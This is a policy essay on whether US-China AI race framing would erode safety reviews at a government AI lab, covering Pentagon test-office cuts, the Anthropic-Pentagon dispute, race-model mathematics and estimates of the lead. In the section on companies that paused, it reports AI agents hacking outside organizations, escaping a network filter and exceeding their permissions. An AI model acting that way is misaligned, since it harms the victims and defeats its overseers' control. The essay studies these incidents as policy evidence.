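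In a May 27 memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth wrote that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office that made it harder to deploy the best systems quickly. He cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). GAO later found that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the testing of 173 weapon systems. The office lost many of the staff who assess individual weapons.

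Hegseth's stated reasons for the cut were efficiency and faster deployment, so it is weaker evidence about race framing than the January strategy. Both orders leave statutory requirements in place. The cut removed functions that no statute required, and the board can waive only non-statutory requirements.

Congress can use this limit to protect testing. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the annual defense act for fiscal year 2026. Many of them speed up adoption, but others require the Pentagon to develop standards for its use of AI and to set up a committee of senior officials to make policy on evaluating AI. Michael's board can't waive those duties. However, Congress didn't say how strict the standards must be, so Hegseth's own officials will decide that.

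### A company that wouldn't remove its limits

The January strategy also required "any lawful use" language in the Pentagon's AI contracts within 180 days, or by early July. Anthropic, whose model Claude was the first frontier system on the government's classified networks, refused. The company objected to mass surveillance of Americans and to weapons that attack targets without human intervention, according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026).

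Michael gave the Pentagon's side soon afterwards in a talk quoted in iTnews' *AI contract restrictions could threaten military missions, US official says*. He said he had found dozens of restrictions in AI contracts from the Biden years, including one against planning an operation that might lead to explosions. If an operator broke the terms, he said, the model could in theory "just stop in the middle of an operation". He didn't name the company, but Claude was the only model on the classified systems when he reviewed the contracts. His worry is reasonable, because a commander can't rely on a system that its supplier might switch off during a battle.

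The Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum and raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act against it (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*). On February 27 Trump banned the company from government business. Common Dreams reported that Hegseth demanded access "for every LAWFUL purpose" and announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. That label, normally used for firms tied to foreign adversaries, bars military contractors from using the company's products in their Pentagon work.

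Within hours OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested the department had agreed to similar restrictions. If he was right, the restrictions alone don't explain why the Pentagon punished Anthropic.

The Pentagon also found Claude hard to give up. A March 6 memo let units keep using it "in rare and extraordinary circumstances" if they had no alternative and submitted a plan to reduce the risks, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon Opens Door to Anthropic Use Beyond 6-Month Phaseout* (2026). The government had labeled Claude a threat to national security, but Central Command used it through Palantir's Maven system in Operation Epic Fury, the war with Iran, as described in Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026).

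Two courts then reached opposite results, because Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was invalid and that it unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude once it was in use. The majority thought the designation was justified because Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

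Seventeen former national security officials from both parties asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear Anthropic's suit, warning that the ruling would threaten every defense contractor. On November 18 the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

This dispute was about how the military may use a finished model, so strictly speaking nobody overrode a safety review. But CNAS traces it partly to different views of how reliable and well aligned the models are. A developer that thinks its system isn't reliable enough to choose targets alone is making a judgment much like a safety reviewer's.

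Anthropic could afford to refuse. It says it lost billions of dollars in business because of the exclusion, but its stock market listing on November 19 raised $81.3 billion, the most ever, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a news report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. The next day Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk because "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do" (*"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026, on Freedom Bunker, a partisan site that quotes the interview at length).

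The refusal kept Claude's limits in place but didn't stop the Pentagon, which had other suppliers. A scientist in a government AI lab who insisted on the same two limits would have no other customers and no shares to sell, and could not sue over a contract.

### A presidential order that requires testing

An order Trump signed five months after the Pentagon's strategy is the best evidence against the view that race framing displaces safety reviews. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5 and known as Memorandum 11, replaces a 2024 Biden memorandum and tells the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. But the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says they must also ensure that the systems they use are "robust, steerable, controllable" and keep clear lines of accountability.

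Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks this is a serious standard. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Horowitz, he says it means in practice that agencies test a system before deployment, monitor it in use, and can cut it off when it goes wrong. The government is to build its own ways to check systems, including independent evaluation and a dedicated test range. He reads the memorandum as requiring both speed and safeguards, without trading one for the other.

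His co-author Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official under Biden, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than change. He has more doubts about how the memorandum will be carried out than about its wording, because the White House has acted throughout its term as if nothing limited executive power. The privacy group EPIC is harsher in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), saying that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

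As Nguyen describes it, the memorandum sets no passing test score, and someone still has to decide what "robust" requires. It makes commanders and agency heads, rather than an outside regulator, responsible for AI, so the official who wants a system also answers for its safety. The Biden administration had sent frontier models to a civilian standards agency for voluntary testing. Moving the tests into the national security agencies lets testers examine secret uses that civilians couldn't, but it also puts the testers under people who want the systems quickly.

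It also makes refusal riskier for suppliers. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the policies in the memorandum, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. No company may disable or materially change a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier that found a dangerous flaw after deployment would therefore need the government's permission to withdraw the model.

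Memorandum 11 and the January strategy conflict if a test would take longer than 30 days. The president's order outranks Hegseth's, and a Pentagon board can't ordinarily waive a presidential requirement. But the Pentagon writes the internal rules that put the president's order into effect, and the board might waive those. If a published waiver or delay shows which document the Pentagon followed, it would be better evidence of the effect of race framing than the text of either one.

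### Brakes, task forces and the accord

In September 2026 several AI company leaders, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. Trump rejected this. Axios reported that he thought the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president. On September 26 he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News and the Associated Press.

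The day he made that vow, he also signed the voluntary accord on safety audits. The accord sets no penalties for companies that break it, according to VOA. Its first deadlines fall at the end of December 2026, so it is too early to know whether the companies will comply.

The Super Intelligence Force that Trump announced in October has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend a federal role. It has no power to regulate. Its leaders, Jay Clayton and Scott Kupor, have both argued against slowing down. Its members include Emil Michael, the official in charge of waiving the Pentagon's tests.

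The Justice Department's task force focuses mostly on misuse. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, its founding memo lists foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters as threats, and also calls for proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". An AI system that escaped its developer's control would not fit easily among those threats.

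*Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model* (Kelley, 2026) reports that more than 30 people from industry and universities signed a letter in June 2026 asking the administration to stop holding back an Anthropic model. They cited international competition and the need to repair weaknesses in computer networks. Here outsiders used race framing to push for a release, while the government was the cautious side.

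The main federal actions since 2025 don't fit well with the prediction that officials will ask companies to slow down more often than they urge them to hurry. People who expect a government AI lab to be careful make this prediction.

| Date | Action | Effect on speed | Whose use it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Cut to the Pentagon's test office | Faster | The military's |
| January 2026 | Pentagon AI strategy | Faster | The military's |
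| February and March 2026 | Ban on Anthropic and supply chain label | Fewer limits on use | The military's |
| June 2026 | Memorandum 11 | Faster, with required testing | The military's and intelligence agencies' |
| June 2026 | Hold on an Anthropic model | Slower | Companies' and the public's |
| September 2026 | Accord with six companies | Little so far; audits are voluntary | Companies' and the public's |
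| September 2026 | Trump's refusal of "brakes" | No slowdown | Everyone's |

Officials held back a model that outsiders were going to use, but they hurried the models that the government wanted for itself. Michael told CNBC in May that Anthropic's Mythos model was "a separate national security moment" because it was good at finding and repairing software weaknesses, and that the whole government was handling it. A government AI lab would build systems mainly for the government's own use, so the Pentagon's record is the better guide to how leaders would treat the lab. But seven actions by one administration are a small sample, and another president might behave differently.

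### Companies that stopped

The companies face the same race and have sometimes paused work anyway. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI suspended for two weeks the training that prepares its newest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests. It then halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

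OpenAI's two-week pause didn't solve the problem. On September 20 an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models wherever tools were involved, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

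Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. The company had planned to release it in October but held it back because, in internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of its permissions. This is the closest private-sector parallel to the reviewers who reject a finished system and ask for more time.

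The companies deserve only limited credit for pausing. Most of the pauses came after a system had already attacked someone or escaped a control. On September 3, six days after restarting its largest training run, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. It had placed the model at the highest risk level for hacking, though it restricted the most dangerous abilities. In February Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Race framing had weakened the promise, but an accident still led Anthropic to pause part of its work.

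### Whether a government lab would have the same reasons

The companies stopped partly because outsiders knew about the attack. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. The victim of an attack by a secret government lab could also disclose it, but only the lab could identify its source, and that information would be classified.

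Outsiders could also punish the companies. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach, and the Federal Trade Commission was already looking into several AI companies. The commission regulates businesses, so it would have no authority over a government lab. Victims could sue the government for negligence under the Federal Tort Claims Act, but the law excludes claims over discretionary decisions by officials, and the government would argue that deploying a system is such a decision.

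The companies had financial reasons both for and against pausing. A pause delayed new products, but OpenAI could keep selling the models it had already released, and a model that exceeds its permissions is a bad product for any customer. A government lab would not have to worry about lost revenue or customers.

OpenAI and Anthropic were also able to pause around the same time, in August, so neither lost much ground to the other. In September, Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company. If a government lab absorbed the leading companies, its main rival would be in China, and its leaders would probably not expect China to pause with them.

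A government lab would still have some reasons to stop. A system that ignores its limits threatens the people who run it, and officers don't want weapons they can't control. The military does ground equipment after accidents. In December 2023 the Pentagon grounded its whole V-22 Osprey fleet for three months after a crash off Japan killed eight airmen, even though the units that flew the aircraft had missions waiting. The crash was obvious to everyone, though, and nobody claimed that China would win a race during those three months.

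The largest difference between the companies and a government lab is who makes the decision. Altman and Amodei could stop work while the president was promising no brakes, because he wasn't their superior. The director of a government AI lab would need his consent, or at least his silence. Trump could have invoked the Defense Production Act to press the companies to resume, but there is no public sign that he tried. He may have thought the pauses were wise, or not wanted the blame for the next escape. Either motive could also lead a president to leave a government lab's reviewers alone. But he could give his own lab an order in private, while he would have to announce an order to a company.

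## Whether a lead over China would ease the pressure

A president who thinks the country is comfortably ahead of China has less reason to order a lab to hurry. For this reason, people who expect a government AI lab to be careful put great weight on the lead. In the *Situational Awareness* chapter "The Free World Must Prevail", Aschenbrenner writes that "every month of lead will matter for safety", because in a tight race each country would be too afraid of the other to take precautions. If he is right, the pressure on reviewers should fall as the lead grows.

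### A mathematical model of a race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts this argument into a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and four quantities determine the outcome.

- Capability (c) is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. With a larger μ, skill matters more and cutting corners matters less.
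- Safety level (s) runs from 0, no precautions, to 1, total safety. Each team chooses its own. If the team wins, s is also the probability that its AI works without a disaster.
- Score is capability minus safety level, and the highest score wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down.
- Enmity (e) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a team minds losing. A team gets 1 point if its own AI succeeds, 0 if the winner causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds.

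Suppose the United States has a capability of 1.5 and China 1.2, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If the United States chooses a safety level of 0.7, its score is 0.8. China can beat that with a safety level just under 0.4, which gives it almost 0.4 points. Letting the United States win gives China only 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35, so China lowers its safety level to win and the United States has to respond. If the United States chooses 0.6 instead, China would have to drop below 0.3 to win, which would give it less than the 0.3 it gets by losing. China no longer gains by lowering its safety level, so the United States wins with a 40% chance of disaster.

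The general rule is that the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

A bigger lead makes the winner more careful, but greater enmity can cancel the benefit. Race framing affects both. An adviser who says that China is weeks away lowers the president's estimate of the lead, and one who calls defeat unacceptable raises the enmity. If the true lead is 0.5 and the president believes it is 0.1, the United States accepts an 80% chance of disaster when the risk could have been zero.

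### Why knowing more can be worse

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, their formulas give no chance of disaster if neither team knows either capability. The chance is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both teams know both.

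A team that doesn't know how it compares with its rival gains little by reducing safety. If it lowers its safety level from 1 to 0.9, it is about 5 percentage points more likely to win. But it also adds a 10% chance of disaster to the half of races it would have won anyway, which cancels that gain. A team that knows its rival is just behind knows that a small cut in safety will decide the race. Learning that it is far ahead doesn't make a team safer in this example, since it would have taken every precaution anyway.

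Two governments that can't see each other's progress can't know that they are close, which seems to favor secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues suggest keeping private knowledge secret when enmity is high, though they warn that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements. But a classified lab wouldn't produce the ignorance they describe, because the president would still get an intelligence estimate of China's progress, probably one that is too high. A president who wrongly feels sure that China is close will behave like one who knows it. The reassuring result applies only to a president who admits to not knowing how close China is.

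### What the model leaves out

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level without a chance to see how the race develops and slow down. All the teams know the payoffs and feel the same enmity, and nobody can steal the leader's work. The model also assumes that a disaster hurts every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. It leaves out enmity above 1, the "Better dead than Red" case in which a team would rather have a disaster than see its rival win. It also has no reviewers, so it can't show how a disagreement inside a team would end.

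Later models change some of these assumptions. *To regulate or not* (2019) spreads the race over many rounds, in which careful players spend more and move more slowly. Players who skip precautions do best when the goal is near, so a president's belief that the race is almost over could matter as much as the size of the lead. But in that model, the risk falls only on the player who takes it.

The result is bleaker in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), where a disaster harms everyone and the winner gains a large advantage. In this model, both sides race however large the disaster would be, because a player who holds back still suffers if the rival's system fails. If the model is right, reviewers who warned a president that the potential disaster was even larger than expected would not change the decision to race.

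Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a formal model to argue instead that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The models give different results because they rest on different assumptions, and nobody has fitted any of them to a real race between governments. In all of them, what leaders believe about the rival matters at least as much as the rival's actual progress.

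### How far behind China is

Estimates of the US lead over China differ widely, partly because some compare test scores and others compare dates. The gaps in test scores look small. Stanford's 2026 AI Index called the difference "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model ahead by 2.7% in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026)). In October China Daily, a state newspaper, put it at about 3% (*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026)).

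Estimates of the lead in months are more useful than test scores for deciding whether there is time for a review, because a few points on a test can take many months to gain. In spring 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the best Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind. CAISI's tests covered cybersecurity, software development, math, natural sciences and abstract reasoning, and it reported that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that an independent index showed the gap holding steady, and that CAISI may have a political agenda. In July Britain's AI Security Institute found that the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to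 ten months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

The newest figures show the United States ahead. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, according to Epoch AI estimates cited in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December. The estimates use the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November that the gap could grow to nine months, after Washington made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and American labs made their models harder to copy. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47, though the index had recently changed its method.

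All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. American companies often wait months to release their best models, so ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch's figure. Outsiders would probably underestimate how advanced a secret U.S. government lab was, but the same would be true of a secret Chinese lab.

A four-month review would fit inside most estimates of the lead, and it might shorten the lead by less than four months. Chinese labs learn a great deal from American models, partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. If American companies delay a release, Chinese labs have to wait for the new model too, so ChinaTalk expects release delays to preserve the lead. This effect helps a government lab less, because the lab might never release its systems, and its reviewers might also forbid using a new system for research inside the lab.

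Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the United States could slow its AI research to a fraction of full speed and still match China's. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and he considers this a stronger advantage than a research lead of a few months. He concedes that the advantage could weaken if export controls failed or China pooled its computing power. Estimates of the computing gap also vary widely. ChinaTalk cites one in which the top American labs have 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs.

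### How large a lead would be enough

Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. He adds that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger. But with a lead of about seven months, the United States could slow down alone for only about that long, and would need an agreement with China or a larger lead for the rest. Amodei also has a commercial interest in a larger lead, since stricter controls on chips and copying would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

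Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, quotes his argument and asks how large the lead has to be. On a recent trip to Washington, several people told her that the United States should get further ahead so that it could be comfortable slowing down, but nobody had a clear answer when she asked how far was far enough. She writes that, judging from their policies, the implicit answer is "the larger, the better".

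Qian's explanation is that people judge the race by more than model tests. They see that China produces about twice as much electricity as the United States, trains many engineers and has abundant data, and conclude that it's about to catch up. Qian thinks none of these would matter much during a slowdown. Most Chinese electricity isn't available for AI, for example, and extra power can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks. Of 100 leading Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. If she is right, a government lab could extend its lead by a year without reassuring the president, because the worry comes from China's resources rather than the size of the lead.

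A few conversations in Washington are weak evidence, and wanting the largest possible lead isn't irrational when nobody can measure it well. Amodei's rule differs from the attitude Qian describes. Under his rule, even a small lead allows some delay, and a president who followed it today would grant the reviewers their four months. But the rule never requires anyone to use the lead to slow down. An adviser can always say that the country should widen the lead first, and Qian fears that this habit will become a permanent argument against regulation.

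### Whether China is racing at all

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that the case for a race assumes a rival is racing or soon will be. The USCC's 2024 report recommended a Manhattan Project-like program on this basis, and one commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Critics soon noticed that the report, which runs to almost 800 pages, mentions AGI only a handful of times, always while calling for the United States to build it. The report contains no evidence for Helberg's claim. China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 set targets for industry, including a sector worth a trillion yuan, and did not mention a leap to superintelligence.

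Kyle Chan told the House committee on China that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through manufacturing, healthcare and government services, and that AGI isn't their goal. China's guidelines of October 2026 mostly fit this account. According to VOA, their 19 measures promote AI throughout industry and call for systems to monitor the technology and respond to emergencies, but they also call for faster breakthroughs in strategic technologies, which Washington could read as racing. Published plans can't prove what China's aims are, and those aims may have changed since 2017.

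Chinese companies have recently become more careful too, although developers had published safety reports for only 3.6% of 857 Chinese model releases since 2021. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) reports that Tencent has since published an 81-page safety document with outside evaluations, and that Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its latest model. She thinks Beijing has its own reason for caution, since the Communist Party has little to gain from AI it can't control.

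In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for serious AI incidents and a regular dialogue. On November 10 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). No such exchange is public yet, but if it happened, reviewers at a government lab could point out that their Chinese counterparts also had to wait for test results.

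Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit on November 19 that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision an AI makes. The Chinese account, as quoted by Thorbecke, has one general line about keeping AI under human control. Hours before the meeting, Trump told other leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that the US had tightened its chip controls that same week. A president who is both talking to China about safety and trying to slow it down could cite either policy to the lab's reviewers.

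### Whether the framing follows the gap

If race framing depended on the size of the gap, we would expect people to press less for speed when China looked further behind. Estimates of the gap moved in both directions during 2026, which allows a rough check.

*The US-China AI war heats up* (Washington Examiner) claimed in May that China had "closed the gap", soon after CAISI had reported the opposite. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports Trump saying in September that the United States was ahead and must not lose its lead. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes the Treasury secretary as saying in November that "obviously the U.S. is ahead" and then "We must stay ahead."

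| 2026 | Estimated gap | Argument at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May | About eight months and widening, by CAISI's measure | China has caught up, so policymakers must respond (a Washington Examiner commentary) |
| July | Four to seven months and narrowing, by the British institute's measure | China is catching up, so the US can't afford to slow down (David Sacks, White House adviser) |
| September | Three to six months for open-weight models, by Mozilla's estimate | The US is ahead and must protect its lead (Trump) |
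| November | Six to seven months, perhaps growing to nine | The US is ahead and must stay ahead (Bessent) |

People cited both narrow and wide gaps as reasons to hurry. This suggests that race framing mostly persists regardless of the measured gap, though four statements by different people are weak evidence. But Frudd reports that after the summit Trump told Fox News that the United States led "by a lot" and that he wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He may have felt able to call for regulation because of the lead. However, he had already agreed to the incident channel in September, when China seemed closer, and he ruled out any regulation that would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

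The "missile gap" of the late 1950s suggests that discovering a lead may not end an arms race. American politicians claimed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, but it had about four when the United States had dozens. President Kennedy's administration learned this in 1961 and still built a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union was also building more missiles, so the arms race had other causes.

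No president has yet responded to a two-year AI lead, which might feel different from a lead of seven months. Smaller changes could still show whether the size of the lead matters. The Pentagon has kept its 30-day target for deploying new models while estimates of the lead have moved between about four and nine months. If the lead reached a year and Hegseth allowed more time for tests, that would support those who expect a longer lead to bring more caution. If he shortened the tests whenever China gained ground but never lengthened them when it fell further behind, that would support Qian.

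A president could also decide how large a lead is enough before the lab has a system to deploy. For example, the president could promise reviewers four months of tests whenever CAISI estimated the lead at more than six months. The Super Intelligence Force could propose a rule like this in its recommendations. Agreeing on a number will be much harder once a system is finished and an adviser is saying that China is weeks away.
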